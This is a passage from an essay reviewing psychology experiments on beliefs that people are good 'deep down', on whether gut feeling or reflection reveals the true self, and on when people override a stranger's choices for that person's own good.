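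This is suggestive, but participants answered all three questions in the same sitting, so the analysis cannot establish which judgments caused which. The question about Maria's deeper feelings is also very close to the question about happiness. Anyone who thinks she secretly feels differently about her pleasant life will naturally rate her as less happy, whatever they believe about true selves. Even the characters who lived badly had an average happiness rating of 5.21, well above the midpoint, so most participants were still willing to call them happy.

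In the other three experiments, the questions mentioned the true self explicitly. One was about Jim, who either believes in racial discrimination but sometimes feels drawn to treat everyone equally, or believes in equality but sometimes feels drawn to discriminate. Participants were more willing to say that he valued equality than that he valued discrimination, although in both versions he wished the feeling would go away. Another used the assassin who breaks a resolution either to quit or to kill, a story later used to test misanthropes. In the last, which compared deliberate and impulsive acts, participants blamed a man less for smashing a car window in uncontrollable anger than for doing it calmly, but gave him about as much praise for handing his only jacket to a homeless man out of overwhelming sympathy as for doing so deliberately. True-self ratings helped explain all three patterns,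 though the difference between praise and blame was only marginally significant.

Newman and colleagues tested the causal claim directly in a fifth experiment. They told 570 participants that a man named John was either good or evil at the core of his being, then gave them one of the earlier stories with John as the main character. If people normally describe wrongdoers as they do because they assume the true self is good, telling them that John's is evil should change how they describe him.

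| Judgment about John | Effect of calling him evil deep down (Cohen's d) |
| --- | --- |
| He values the racial discrimination he feels drawn to | 0.10 |
| He is happy while living a bad life | 0.53 |
| He is weak-willed for failing to carry out a killing or theft | 0.16 |
| He deserves blame for a bad act done on impulse | 0.35 |

All four effects went in the predicted direction, and together they were statistically reliable. But with only about 70 people in each condition, effects of 0.10 and 0.16 are too small to distinguish from zero. The result for happiness is much stronger, and it also helps rule out the alternative explanation that people avoid calling a bad person happy because the word sounds like approval. If that were the reason, participants should have rated an evil John less happy than a good John doing the same things, but they rated the evil John happier.

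Newman and colleagues think the effects may have been modest because people look for some good even in someone they know to be evil, such as Satan in *Paradise Lost* or Darth Vader. But the participants seem to have accepted what they were told, since their ratings of John's true self differed by almost four points on a seven-point scale between the two versions. A simpler explanation is that beliefs about the true self are one of several influences on these judgments.

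### Do people think only other people are good deep down?

None of this explains why people assume that human beings are good rather than bad. One proposal is that people view human beings favorably in general, a tendency known as a person-positivity bias. Young children, for example, expect unfortunate traits such as poor eyesight, and even a missing finger, to disappear as someone grows up. The main alternative explanation is essentialism. If people assume that things in general have good hidden essences, the true self may be only one example.

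The two explanations make different predictions about things that aren't people. *The good ship Theseus* (De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) tested these predictions with a university, a nation, a band, a conference and a scientific paper. In one story, some departments at Eastford University encourage students to think for themselves, while others have lecturers read aloud from a textbook. Over the years, the university replaces some of its departments until most encourage independent thinking (an improvement) or most have lecturers read aloud (a decline). Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the new Eastford was not really the same university. Across the five entities, they agreed more after a decline (5.33) than after an improvement (4.35).

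Participants might have assumed that Eastford's founders intended the good teaching but not the bad. A second experiment therefore stated that both kinds of feature were intentional and made clear which was more common at the start. In one version, most regions of a small country deliberately teach people to speak freely and later teach them to discriminate, and in another the change is reversed. Decline still seemed to disrupt identity more than improvement did, though the gap was smaller (5.67 compared with 4.99). In a third experiment, participants' ratings of whether the thing still reflected its true essence accounted for much of the difference between decline and improvement.

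The observer's politics mattered here too. In a separate study, De Freitas and colleagues used cases such as a conference whose talks came to be almost entirely about either climate change or military technology. Liberals were more likely to say that something had lost its identity when it became more conservative, and conservatives when it became more liberal. So observers' values affect judgments about things with no inner life, as they do judgments about Ruth.

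These results are hard to explain if the bias applies only to individual people. But universities, nations, bands and conferences are groups of people, and people write scientific papers, so a favorable view of humanity could still affect how participants judged them. Judgments about a volcano or a mosquito would be a cleaner test. The researchers also excluded more than a quarter of participants in each of the three experiments for failing comprehension questions.

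Essentialism also gives a good account of why people think there is a true self, but further evidence is needed to explain why they think it is good. According to *Reply to decision letter #372*, a reviewer of Lee and Feldman's replication raised this point about his own research. Lee and Feldman had cited a 2019 paper by Christy and co-authors as evidence that essentialist thinking contributes to belief in good true selves, and the reviewer objected that its studies had not examined beliefs about morality.

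In an online discussion of the research with Strohminger, Paulo Sousa speculated that people evolved to presume that others are good because the presumption makes it easier to cooperate. Another participant argued that it might be rational to attribute one's own morality to someone else's true self. If I don't know what you care about most deeply, my own values may be my best guess. This would explain why liberals and conservatives reach different answers without assuming that either group is biased. But such a guess is only reasonable about people who are likely to resemble the person guessing, and every story in the political study began by describing someone "different from you in almost every way".

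### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

David Faraci and David Shoemaker, two philosophers who study moral responsibility, argue that people may not presume everyone is good, and may simply excuse bad behavior when they can see an excuse. In *Good Selves, True Selves*, they told 307 participants about Tom, a committed racist. Tom had grown up either in a home that taught him to respect everyone or on an isolated island where he learned that he had a duty to humiliate people who were not white. As an adult, he sees a Black man fall in the street and either spits on him or, against his own beliefs, helps him up. Participants rated how much blame or praise Tom deserved on a scale from 1 to 7.

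| What Tom does | Raised to respect everyone | Raised to be racist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spits on the man (blame) | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Helps the man up (praise) | 4.3 | 4.9 |

Participants blamed Tom less if he had a racist upbringing, but they did not praise him less. They also thought that spitting expressed his true self less if he had grown up on the island, but did not think this about helping. So far, this fits the idea that people see the true self as good.

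When Tom had grown up learning respect, participants thought his spitting expressed his true self more than any of the other Toms' actions did, and much more than helping did for the man with the same upbringing. If people assumed that everyone is good deep down, they should have been reluctant to attribute such an ugly act to his true self. Faraci and Shoemaker conclude that people excuse a wrongdoer when something outside his control, such as a terrible childhood or a fit of rage, readily explains the act, and otherwise take the act to be his own.

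Faraci and Shoemaker find further support in a well-known experiment by Joshua Knobe, in which a company chairman adopts a policy without caring how it will affect the environment. People say he harmed the environment intentionally if the policy does damage, but not that he helped it intentionally if the policy does good. Faraci and Shoemaker see this as the opposite of what people would say if they believed that true selves are good. Newman and colleagues had already argued that such cases may be different, because the studies asked about the chairman's attitudes, not what he is like deep down. People could think he is hostile to the environment and still believe he has a better self underneath.

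The experiment with Tom is harder to dismiss, because it asked about the true self, but its comparison is uneven. Tom acts on beliefs he chose when he spits, but goes against them on a single occasion when he helps. An action that fits a man's whole outlook will naturally seem to reveal more about him. A fairer comparison would add a version in which Tom rejects a racist upbringing, comes to believe in equality and then helps the man up. Faraci and Shoemaker acknowledge that this case is missing, but doubt that adding it would change much.

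They also point out that participants in these experiments lose nothing by being generous. Someone reading about Tom on a computer can easily make allowances for his childhood, but might be less forgiving if asked to imagine being the man on the ground. The same caution applies to other studies of the true self, in which participants judge strangers who have done nothing to them.

### When do people blame the situation?

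Simon Cullen argues in *When do circumstances excuse?* that a belief that others are good deep down can lead people to excuse bad behavior. In a 1973 experiment, seminary students hurrying to give a sermon were much less likely to stop for a man who seemed to be injured. People who hear about it tend to blame the hurry rather than the students. The traditional explanation is that they reason roughly as a scientist would, by asking whether the students would have helped under other circumstances. Cullen argues that they also consider whether the behavior was bad. A bad act does not fit their belief in a good true self, so they look for its cause in the situation.

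In Cullen's first study, 364 participants who passed comprehension checks read about Mark, a Christian who thinks homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. After a fight with his father, Mark shares a bottle of wine with a male friend and they have sex. Participants rated eight explanations for the encounter. Some were about Mark himself, such as that he is gay, and others were about his circumstances, such as the influence of his new friends. The more favorable participants' attitudes toward gay men, the more they endorsed explanations about Mark (a correlation of .32) and the less they endorsed explanations about his circumstances (−.45). Their beliefs about whether the encounter reflected Mark's true self partly accounted for the first correlation.

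Cullen tested whether prejudiced participants chose these explanations because they believed that same-sex attraction depends on circumstances. He gave participants different information about how much Mark's behavior depended on his situation, but in both the United States and India this had no clear effect on which explanations they preferred. Attitudes also predicted how people explained a woman's decision to have an abortion and a person's conversion to Islam.

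Cullen, Faraci and Shoemaker therefore agree that excuses and true-self judgments are linked, but they disagree about which comes first. Cullen argues that people look for an excuse because they already believe Mark is good. Faraci and Shoemaker think an obvious excuse leads people to separate the bad act from the real person, perhaps without any underlying belief in goodness. Cullen's results for Mark cannot settle this, since every reader was given the fight, the wine and the new friends as excuses. The experiment with Tom varied the excuse, and true-self ratings changed when it did, which gives some support to Faraci and Shoemaker's view. A decisive study would vary both the excuse and readers' moral approval of the same act.

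All of these explanations are consistent with the disagreement between Ruth's neighbors. The ratings would look the same whether the conservative thinks Ruth's essence is good by conservative standards, or sees her environmentalism as a mistake and gives her the benefit of the doubt by attributing it to her friends.

### Beings that are evil by nature

Demons and other malevolent spirits are a possible counterexample. The International Cognition & Culture Institute's *The True Self, Supernatural Agents, and the Problem of Evil* responds to research on the true self by asking how people's ideas about agency relate to their moral evaluations. Many religious traditions include beings with minds and intentions whose nature is to do harm. A believer who hears that a demon was kind to a traveler may well suspect a trick and conclude that the demon has not yet shown its true nature.

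If so, people do not assume that everything with a mind is good deep down. This is compatible with a person-positivity bias, since demons are not people, but harder for a broad essentialist theory to explain. Demons seem to be the kind of thing to which people attribute a fixed inner essence, and that essence is bad. The theory could still be right if people assume that an essence is good until they learn otherwise. It would also be easier to defend if, as has been tentatively suggested, people understand a thing's essence through its purpose, because a being whose purpose is to torment others fulfils it by being cruel.

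People whom a community regards as evil by nature would be a more serious problem. Participants accepted that John was evil only because the researchers told them he was. This leaves open what people believe about real neighbors or enemies whom their culture condemns. A study could test this by repeating the Omar design with characters from a group that participants consider wicked, to see whether a turn to kindness still seems to reveal more of the true self than a turn to cruelty.

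### Opponents

People also think badly of their political and ethnic rivals, though less strongly. In *Deep down my enemy is good* (2018), Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara reported that thinking about the true self reduces bias between groups. People tend to see members of their own group as mostly good and members of the other group as mostly bad. But neither, as the two psychologists put it in Pacific Standard's *Belief in a Noble 'True Self' May Help Heal Our Divisions*, "is viewed as rotten to the core". According to the article, drawing attention to this belief could help reduce hatred and hostility toward outsiders.

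The finding is encouraging, but people can think better of an opponent's true self without thinking better of the opponent's views. Judging by the ratings of Ruth's neighbors, a conservative who looks for the good in a liberal may find something that looks conservative. Cullen found that when liberals and conservatives explain why someone supports the rival ideology, both emphasize the person's surroundings and play down the person's own agency. Explaining a neighbor's vote only by where she grew up is kinder than calling her wicked, but it also makes her reasons easier to ignore.

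## Do people locate the true self in reflection or in gut feeling?

Someone can believe that people are good deep down without believing that long reflection brings out that goodness. Designers who want to serve idealized preferences usually rely on such reflection. But if people locate the true self in spontaneous feeling, they might see a conclusion reached after a year's reflection as something the person had argued himself into. Their belief in a good true self would then give them no reason to prefer that conclusion.

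### Mark Pierpont

Knobe (2011) introduced the problem to newspaper readers with the case of Mark Pierpont, an important figure in the evangelical Christian effort to "cure" gay people of their desires. Pierpont was himself attracted to men and constantly fought urges he considered sinful. As the Uehiro Centre's *What is my “true self”?* points out, many people would have advised him to look within and be true to himself. But that advice is only useful if he knows which part of himself to be true to. He may be a gay man whose religion prevents him from living as he really is, or a Christian who would betray himself by giving in to desires that conflict with his values.

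Philosophers have often favored the Christian reading, or at least the principle behind it. Plato and Aristotle identified the true self with the capacity to reason, and Frankfurt's account of second-order desires also supports this reading, since Pierpont wanted not to want men. When Knobe described the view to people outside philosophy, they were often stunned that anyone believed it. In a passage quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *When a person's true self comes out*, he reports that they were immediately drawn to the opposite view, that careful thought hides the true self and it comes out when someone is drunk or overcome with emotion.

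The writer Noah Millman replied that, from Pierpont's own perspective, the real Pierpont is probably the one in conflict, because both the desire and the repression come from him. Few experiments give participants a natural way to express this view.

### Two men called Mark

The third study by Newman and colleagues was a controlled test, unlike Knobe's conversations, and used two stories that mirror each other. Knobe describes the design in his 2013 talk *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self*. Some participants read about Mark, a secular humanist who travels the world teaching that there is nothing wrong with being gay, but who openly admits that he feels disgust toward gay people. Others read about a Mark modeled on Pierpont, an evangelical Christian who preaches that homosexuality is a sin but is attracted to men. In both stories, Mark's considered belief conflicts with his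 feelings. Participants said whether the belief was part of his true self, and then whether they were liberal or conservative.

| Story | Liberals tended to place in the true self | Conservatives tended to place in the true self |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanist who feels disgust toward gay people | His belief | His disgust |
| Evangelical attracted to men | His desire | His belief |

Each group identified the true self with reason in one story and with feeling in the other, depending on which it approved of. Neither group consistently chose reason or feeling. This extends the earlier finding about observers' values by showing that those values can determine which part of the mind people see as the true self.

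Beliefs about sexuality could account for part of the pattern. Someone who thinks sexual orientation is inborn has a reason to place the evangelical's desire in his true self, whether or not she approves of it. That would not explain why liberals also placed the humanist's belief, rather than his disgust, in his true self, unless they thought he had picked up the disgust from others. Using stories on a different subject would help, as would repeating the study. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self* lists one replication, by Lee and Feldman, which covers only the first two studies.

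The stories of the two Marks also don't rule out a weaker preference for feeling or reason. Readers had strong moral views about both stories, which could easily hide a slight tendency to favor gut feeling. Such a tendency should be easier to see in choices with little moral content.

### DVD players and restaurants

Sam Maglio and Taly Reich began their 2018 paper with a study in which 90 Toronto residents chose between two DVD players, according to Live Science's *When You Go with Your Gut, You Feel Like You*. The researchers told some to go with their gut, told others to deliberate, and gave the rest no instructions. People who had followed their gut felt more strongly than the deliberators that the choice reflected their true selves. Those without instructions gave ratings similar to the deliberators', perhaps because they had deliberated too.

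Maglio and Reich think gut choices feel more certain because they seem to come from the true self. In another experiment, 60 undergraduates picked a restaurant and could then give the researchers the email addresses of friends and family, supposedly to share a coupon. Of those who chose by gut feeling, 57% gave at least one address, compared with 30% of those who deliberated. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference is about eight students.

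In a further experiment, 215 people chose among apartments, and some first learned that where people choose to live reflects who they are. Like relying on gut feeling, this made them more certain of their choice, whether or not they had deliberated. Apparently, people can come to see even a carefully considered decision as an expression of who they are if something prompts them to.

### When should people follow their gut?

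In *Deciding to be Authentic* (2022), Oktar and Lombrozo tested in five experiments whether feeling that a gut choice is authentic leads people to think they ought to choose by gut.

In the first, 654 Americans each considered one of twelve decisions, such as choosing a romantic partner, a kitten, a job candidate or a stock. In the romantic version, you meet Alex and Taylor at a café and feel in your gut that only Alex is a good fit. Later you spend an afternoon with a relationship counselor, listing the characteristics that matter to you and weighting them. Alex scores 35% and Taylor 65%. The analysis is already complete, so participants would save no effort by favoring Alex.

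Averaged over the twelve decisions, participants thought people should rely more on deliberation (5.03 on a seven-point scale) than on intuition (4.25), though they recommended intuition much more for some decisions, such as romance, than for others, such as investment. They also said that they relied on intuition more than they should. So people do not generally recommend deciding by gut feeling, wherever they think the true self lies.

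In the second experiment, 555 participants read about a woman called Sarah facing the same decisions. Overall, participants thought her choice reflected her true self much more when she followed her gut than when she followed her analysis (generalized eta squared, a measure of effect size, was .36). But for investments and medical treatments, they thought the choice based on analysis reflected her true self more.

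Participants in the first experiment had largely recommended intuition for the same decisions in which a gut choice seemed especially authentic, with a correlation of about .8 across the twelve decisions. However, the recommendations correlated even more strongly, at around .9, with participants' views of which method was more reliable. Perhaps they thought Sarah should trust her gut about romance simply because she would find a better partner that way.

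Oktar and Lombrozo designed their third experiment to separate authenticity from reliability. Each of 631 participants read about two women whose gut feelings and analysis agreed, so neither woman had better evidence than the other. Sarah acted because of her gut feeling and Jane because of her analysis. The first two columns below use a scale from 1 to 6, where scores above 3.5 favor Sarah. The last two use a scale from 1 to 7.

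| Decision | Whose choice reflects her true self more? | Who decided in the right way? | People should rely on intuition | People should rely on deliberation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Romance | 4.29 | 3.68 | 4.83 | 4.45 |
| Donations | 4.41 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 5.16 |
| Investment | 4.39 | 2.50 | 3.04 | 5.96 |

In all three cases, participants thought the woman who followed her gut made the decision that better reflected her true self, and the difference was nearly the same size each time. Yet when the decision was about money, they thought the woman who reflected had decided in the right way. So they could see a choice as closer to someone's true self and still disapprove of how she had made it. When asked separately who had decided "more authentically", participants clearly favored the gut for romance but not for investment, so "authentic" and "true self" are not interchangeable in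 these studies.

Because these results are still correlational, Oktar and Lombrozo varied how much authenticity mattered in their fourth experiment. They told 177 people that Alex was making an important but unspecified decision, and that he thought it either extremely important or not at all important that the decision reflect his true, authentic self. When authenticity mattered to Alex, participants recommended intuition more strongly, by 1.36 points out of 7. Their recommendation of deliberation fell by only 0.33, which could have been chance. A fifth experiment, with 526 people and decisions about romance, donations or investment, produced the same pattern, although the effect on intuition was much smaller.

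This is the best evidence that concern for authenticity leads people to favor gut feeling. That preference has a limit, though, because participants gave intuition a larger role without clearly giving deliberation a smaller one. Someone might well want Alex to think hard about a marriage proposal and also pay attention to how he feels.

When authenticity mattered in the fourth experiment, participants also agreed less that Alex should base his decision on an expert's recommendation (by 1.50 points) or an AI's (by 1.70). The fifth experiment found both effects again, but they were weaker. The stories did not say that the AI knew anything about Alex's values, so we cannot tell from this result how people would judge a system that tried to work out what Alex himself would conclude. The result does suggest that a good recommendation may not be enough for people who think the decision should come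 from him.

"Deliberation" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. Sarah scores her options on a list, sometimes with professional help, and her scores either match her feelings or conflict with them. Philosophers who identify the true self with reflection mean something broader, which includes thinking about one's feelings as well as one's reasons. For example, a woman might spend a month asking herself whether she wants to marry at all and end up with a strong feeling that she does. People who dislike choosing a partner by scorecard could easily accept her conclusion as authentic.

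### When the gut favors something bad

People's tendency to locate the true self in gut feeling can conflict with their tendency to see the true self as good. In the first study of *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, about 1,200 people judged scenarios where this could happen. Four scenarios involved neutral actions, such as buying a sandwich or changing a supplier. The other four involved bad ones: taking a drug, stealing a sandwich, recommending a harmful product and switching to a supplier that uses child labor. In some versions, gut feeling favored the action and careful thought opposed it, and in others the reverse. Participants rated how much they, or another person, truly preferred to go ahead, on a scale where 4 meant no true preference.

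Participants rated an action as slightly more of a true preference when gut feeling favored it (3.44) than when careful thought did (3.18), a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. Whether the action was bad had a much larger effect, with average ratings of 3.98 for neutral actions and 2.63 for bad ones, a difference of 0.91 standard deviations.

Participants also said what revealed the true preference. In five of the eight scenarios, significantly more chose the gut than the head, though the gut's share of those answers never reached 60%. The bad actions produced a crossover, as the percentages choosing each source show below. Most of the remaining participants said the preference was the right thing to do.

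| Bad action | Careful thought favors it: gut / head | Gut favors it: gut / head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking a drug | 58 / 21 | 35 / 46 |
| Stealing a sandwich | 40 / 15 | 25 / 37 |
| Recommending a harmful product | 38 / 18 | 26 / 36 |
| Using an unethical supplier | 37 / 16 | 24 / 29 |

Whether gut feeling or careful thought opposed stealing, more participants located the person's true preference in the side that opposed it. Gut feeling led by 20 to 37 percentage points when it opposed the bad action, but careful thought led by only 5 to 12 points when the roles were reversed. People appear to lean slightly toward gut feeling by default, and moral judgment is strong enough to override that lean.

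Another possibility is that participants were guessing what most people want. Few people want to steal sandwiches, so participants might assume that the person in the story doesn't either, and then choose whichever source, reflection or gut feeling, agrees. But in the stories about the two Marks, liberals and conservatives read the same facts about each Mark and came to opposite conclusions, which we would not expect if both groups relied on the same estimate of what people usually want.

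Participants seem largely unaware of how much morality affects their answers. In a supplementary study, 200 people imagined a decision about right and wrong and said what generally reveals a person's true preference. The gut was chosen by 56%, careful thought by 30%, and "whatever is good or right" by only 11.5%. Simply asking people where the true self lies would therefore show a preference for the gut but miss morality's stronger influence on how they judge particular cases.

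### Trusting one's own second thoughts

People may also apply different standards when judging their own true attitudes than when judging other people's. Mata and Vaz, in *Self-other differences in the perceived authenticity of attitudes expressed toward social groups* (2024), asked 216 people to rate their attitudes to ten groups twice, first as fast as possible and then without a time limit. Prejudice is frowned upon toward five of the groups, such as Black people and homeless people, while people feel free to dislike the other five, such as rapists and terrorists. Participants then saw their pairs of answers and judged how far each answer reflected a true attitude. Half of them believed they were judging the most common answers of previous participants, although the answers were their own.

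Participants who knew the answers were their own considered the slow ones more authentic, while those who thought the answers came from others saw no difference overall. The gap was small, about 0.17 standard deviations, but it was in the opposite direction from the preference for gut feeling. Mata and Vaz also cite a 2022 study by Garrison and co-authors in which people regarded self-control as more authentic in themselves and impulsive action as more authentic in others.

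Mata and Vaz suggest that people disown their quick answers because a hint of prejudice threatens their self-image. Consistent with this, slower answers were slightly kinder to groups against which prejudice is frowned upon, and participants judged slow answers more authentic only for those groups. But if self-image were the whole explanation, the difference between judging oneself and judging others should also have been concentrated in those groups, and it was about as large for rapists and terrorists. People may give their own second thoughts more credit than other people's, whatever the thoughts are about.

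This asymmetry is awkward for anyone who hopes that people will accept the results of reflection. A person could trust what she would conclude after long thought while suspecting that her neighbor offers his considered opinion to be polite and really believes his first reaction.

### Deliberate choices in China

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Authentic Self Through Intuitive and Deliberative Modes of Choice*, used a similar method to Maglio and Reich but found the opposite. In their first experiment, 151 people in China chose between products, such as phones and hamburgers, by intuition, by deliberation or however they liked. The deliberators rated their choices as most reflective of their true selves, at 6.16 out of 7, compared with 5.80 for the intuitive group and 5.67 for the group that chose freely.

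Two further experiments controlled how long people had to choose. In the larger one, 256 people chose a partner from four candidates on an imaginary dating app. One group had to answer within ten seconds, and the other had to wait 34 seconds before answering. Deliberate choices again seemed truer (6.03 compared with 5.71), even though romance is the decision for which Oktar and Lombrozo's American participants especially favored intuition. The last experiment, with 124 participants, covered travel, films, party songs and kittens, and found a larger difference.

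Hu and colleagues argue that Chinese people think of the true self as tied to relationships and circumstances, and that choices therefore need deliberation to reflect it well. They also found that people were more confident in deliberate choices, and that this confidence could explain much of why those choices seemed authentic.

The cultural explanation needs more support than these experiments give it. Hu and colleagues did not test a Western group or measure how participants thought of themselves, and nearly all of the participants were women of about 20. The time limits are another problem, because someone given ten seconds to choose a partner may feel that the choice is not really hers even if she trusts her gut. The first experiment had no time limits, but the deliberation group did not report deliberating any more than the people who could choose freely, so it is unclear why their choices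 felt more authentic.

Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat the preference for gut feeling as universal. Earlier cross-cultural research found the good true self effect in every country tested, but people across cultures could agree that the true self is good and still disagree about whether thinking or feeling reveals it.

People within one culture also differ. *True to which self?* reports eleven studies, with 3,264 participants, of how satisfied people are after resisting or giving in to temptation. The more people relied on reason rather than feelings to make decisions, the more satisfying they found restraint. For example, a dieter who relies on reason may be more pleased to have refused cake than one who relies on feelings.

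### What happens when people try to be authentic?

These experiments all ask people to interpret a choice or recommend a way of making one. *Following one's true self and the sacredness of cultural values* (Kim, Christy and colleagues, 2018) instead examined what people would be willing to do when aiming to be authentic. Participants said how much money it would take for them to commit various wrongs, such as kicking a dog hard in the head, on a scale from 1 (they would do it for free) to 8 (they would never do it for any amount). They answered each item more than once, imagining that they were focused on being authentic or on some other way of deciding.

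In the first study, 192 students demanded slightly more when they imagined being authentic (6.17) than when they imagined thinking rationally (5.91). The second study added an instruction to trust one's gut. The average demand was 6.54 for authenticity, 6.46 for gut feeling and 6.33 for rational thinking, and the difference between authenticity and gut feeling was not statistically significant. In the fourth study, students predicted that a typical person would demand more when being authentic (6.13) than when being rational (5.70) or under ordinary circumstances (5.45), so the effect was not only due to students flattering themselves.

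Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that people expect their true selves to keep them from doing wrong. But participants answered the same question under different instructions in succession, and could have guessed that the researchers expected a difference. When Kim and colleagues ran two studies in which each person received only one instruction, they found no effect. They still found an effect when they analyzed all eight of their studies together, and they suggest that people may need to compare the instructions for the difference to matter. If so, aiming to be authentic would only weakly influence someone who has no alternative in mind.

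The instruction to think rationally may also have made people think of bargaining. A person calculating what a bribe is worth is reasoning, but not reflecting on what she values. To check whether people took "be authentic" to mean "be intuitive," Kim and colleagues gave 77 people only the instruction to be authentic and asked how they had made their decisions. On average, participants reported relying on reason and intuition about equally.

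## When do ordinary people think someone's present choice should be overridden?

The wife of the man who scrolls at midnight may be sure that he really wants to read and still not take his phone away. Taking it for his own good would be paternalism. To find out when people are willing to do this, economists have given participants real control over a stranger's options, and bioethics researchers have asked which wishes should count when a dementia patient's current wishes conflict with her earlier ones.

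### Correcting a mistake

In the simplest case, someone is about to make a choice he would not make if he knew the facts. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) recruited 8,004 Americans, a sample that closely resembled the adult population, as "spectators". Each had power over a "stakeholder", a Mechanical Turk worker who would receive a bonus. The stakeholder could take a safe $4 or a gamble with equal chances of paying $10 or nothing. He preferred the gamble because he was wrong about the odds, and would have preferred the $4 if he had known them. The researchers had checked both preferences beforehand and told the spectator about them.

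Half of the spectators could give the stakeholder the correct odds and let him choose. The other half could take away the choice and give him the $4. Since an informed stakeholder would take the $4, both interventions lead to the same result, and if spectators cared only about the result, the two groups should have intervened equally often. Instead, over 85% of the first group supplied the information, while only about a third of the second group removed the gamble. It made little difference whether the stakeholder had miscalculated the odds himself or had received bad information, and Republicans behaved much like everyone else.

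The spectators who could remove the gamble could not inform the stakeholder. About two thirds of them let him act on an error, even though they knew what he would have wanted without it. This is a stronger commitment to free choice than a preference for informing people over forcing them. Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for box A when his diamond is in box B, is in almost the same position. Most of these spectators would apparently rather let him open box A than make him take box B.

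Spectators might have refused because they valued the stakeholder's freedom or because they thought the gamble was better for him. To separate these reasons, Bartling and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,033 new spectators. One group had to assign one of the two options rather than leave the decision to the stakeholder.

| What the spectators could do | Share who did it |
| --- | --- |
| Tell the stakeholder the correct odds | 82.5% |
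| Assign the $4 when they had to assign something | 69.8% |
| Take away the choice and give the stakeholder the $4 | 35.4% |

The difference between the last two rows, 34.4 percentage points, is the estimated share of people who think the $4 is better for the stakeholder but would not force it on him. Bartling and colleagues call them libertarian paternalists, after the view that we may steer people toward what they themselves want as long as they stay free to choose. Another 35.4% would override the choice. The 17.5% who withheld even the information presumably thought the stakeholder was better off with the gamble. The remaining 12.7% would inform him, even though they would have given him the gamble if the decision were theirs.

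No spectator made all three decisions, so these shares depend on assumptions about what people in one group would have done in another. The main one, which seems safe, is that anyone willing to remove the gamble would also have been willing to explain the odds.

More surprisingly, 30% of spectators assigned the gamble to someone they knew would have turned it down if informed. The gamble is worth $5 on average, so they may have thought it was the better deal. Spectators who liked taking risks were also more likely to assign it, and Bartling and colleagues suspect that some relied on their own preferences instead of the stakeholder's.

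The experiment also involved only a few dollars. People might care less about free choice if the mistake could kill someone.

### Making other people patient

Outside a laboratory, people seldom know exactly what someone else would want. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) studied decisions in which participants had to judge for themselves what was good for a stranger. At a laboratory in Cologne, 303 people decided which payments a future participant, the "chooser", could pick from. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €3 today and €10 in six months; or €5 today and €1 in six months. The chooser could get money sooner only by accepting less in total.

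Participants could withhold any options as long as they left at least one. They could also express an opinion without withholding anything, by marking an option as inadvisable or writing the chooser a message. Even so, they withheld the least patient option 33% of the time, compared with 12% for the middle option and 5% for the most patient one. About 38% of participants never withheld anything.

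Most participants who did restrict a chooser's options meant well. In 65% of cases, they said the smaller set was better for the chooser, and one wrote, "I wanted to protect him from himself". In about a quarter of cases, however, they said it was worse for him, which is hard to explain as paternalism.

Economists often justify this kind of protection by citing present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. To test whether participants were protecting choosers from this bias, Ambuehl and colleagues removed the temptation of immediate money from some menus by delaying every payment by a week. Participants then chose more patiently for themselves and expected choosers to do the same, but they withheld impatient options at least as often as they did without the delay. They seem to have disapproved of impatience in general, even without an immediate temptation.

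### Whose ideals?

People who know little about a stranger may reason from their own case. Someone who keeps spending money she wishes she had saved might assume that others share her weakness and remove the option that would tempt her. Ambuehl and colleagues call this projecting one's mistakes. A contented saver might instead project her ideals, thinking that others share her ideal of thrift, or ought to, and removing the options that fall short of it.

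If people project their mistakes, those who choose impatiently for themselves should be the strictest with others, but if they project their ideals, the patient should be the strictest. Participants had made choices about their own money online several days before the laboratory session, in a different format that made it hard to match their answers.

More patient participants were stricter. Among those who withheld any option, the largest immediate payment allowed was about €1 lower for the most patient participant than for the least patient. Participants who never withheld an option showed much the same bias when they had to pick a single option for the chooser. They also judged what was good for a stranger by their own ideals, but did not impose that judgment when they could avoid it.

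Suppose Ben and Clara both spend freely, but Ben is happy to live that way and Clara regrets it. Someone trying to serve each person's own ideals would limit only Clara's options, while a saver who projects her ideals onto others would limit both.

Ambuehl and colleagues ran a version of this comparison by telling participants how the chooser had described himself. Participants were stricter with impatient choosers who regretted their decisions than with those who were content, and on average lowered the largest immediate payment by €0.31. So they did consider what the chooser wanted for himself. The gap between the least and the most patient participants, counting those who never restricted anyone, was €0.61. The two figures come from different menus and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that how much a chooser was restricted depended at least as much on who was deciding for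 him as on whether he wanted help.

This resembles how observers read their own values into a stranger's true self, except that here the stranger loses options as a result. Some of the projection rests on a factual error. Participants expected others to choose much as they did, and patient participants more often underestimated how many choosers their restrictions would affect. Better information could correct that error, but it would not change the mind of someone who knows that Ben is happy and still thinks he should save.

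The pattern also appeared in participants' opinions about actual policies. Lighter drinkers, for example, were more in favor of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

### Deciding for people like oneself

If people project their ideals onto strangers because they know little about them, they might do so less with someone who resembles them. *Far from free* (Brütt and Ernst, 2025) repeated the basic design with a representative sample of 600 Americans. Participants chose the four characteristics most central to their identity from a list of eight that included religion, age and political affiliation. Each then made decisions for two choosers, one from the 10% most similar to them on those characteristics and one from the 10% least similar.

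Participants withheld about a quarter of the options. Similarity made no detectable difference to this figure, but it did seem to affect what participants based their restrictions on. The table shows how the largest immediate payment they allowed changed as their own patience, or the patience they expected of the chooser, rose from the lowest in the sample to the highest. The figures for similar choosers are calculated from Brütt and Ernst's estimates.

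| Change in the largest immediate payment allowed | Dissimilar chooser | Similar chooser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As the participant's own patience rises | −£0.16 | +£0.08 |
| As the patience expected of the chooser rises | −£0.44 | −£0.88 |

When the chooser was similar to them, participants relied heavily on what they expected him to want and hardly at all on their own preferences. When he was dissimilar, they relied less on their expectations and gave some weight to their own preferences. They were also about five percentage points less likely to think a restriction was good for a dissimilar chooser than for a similar one.

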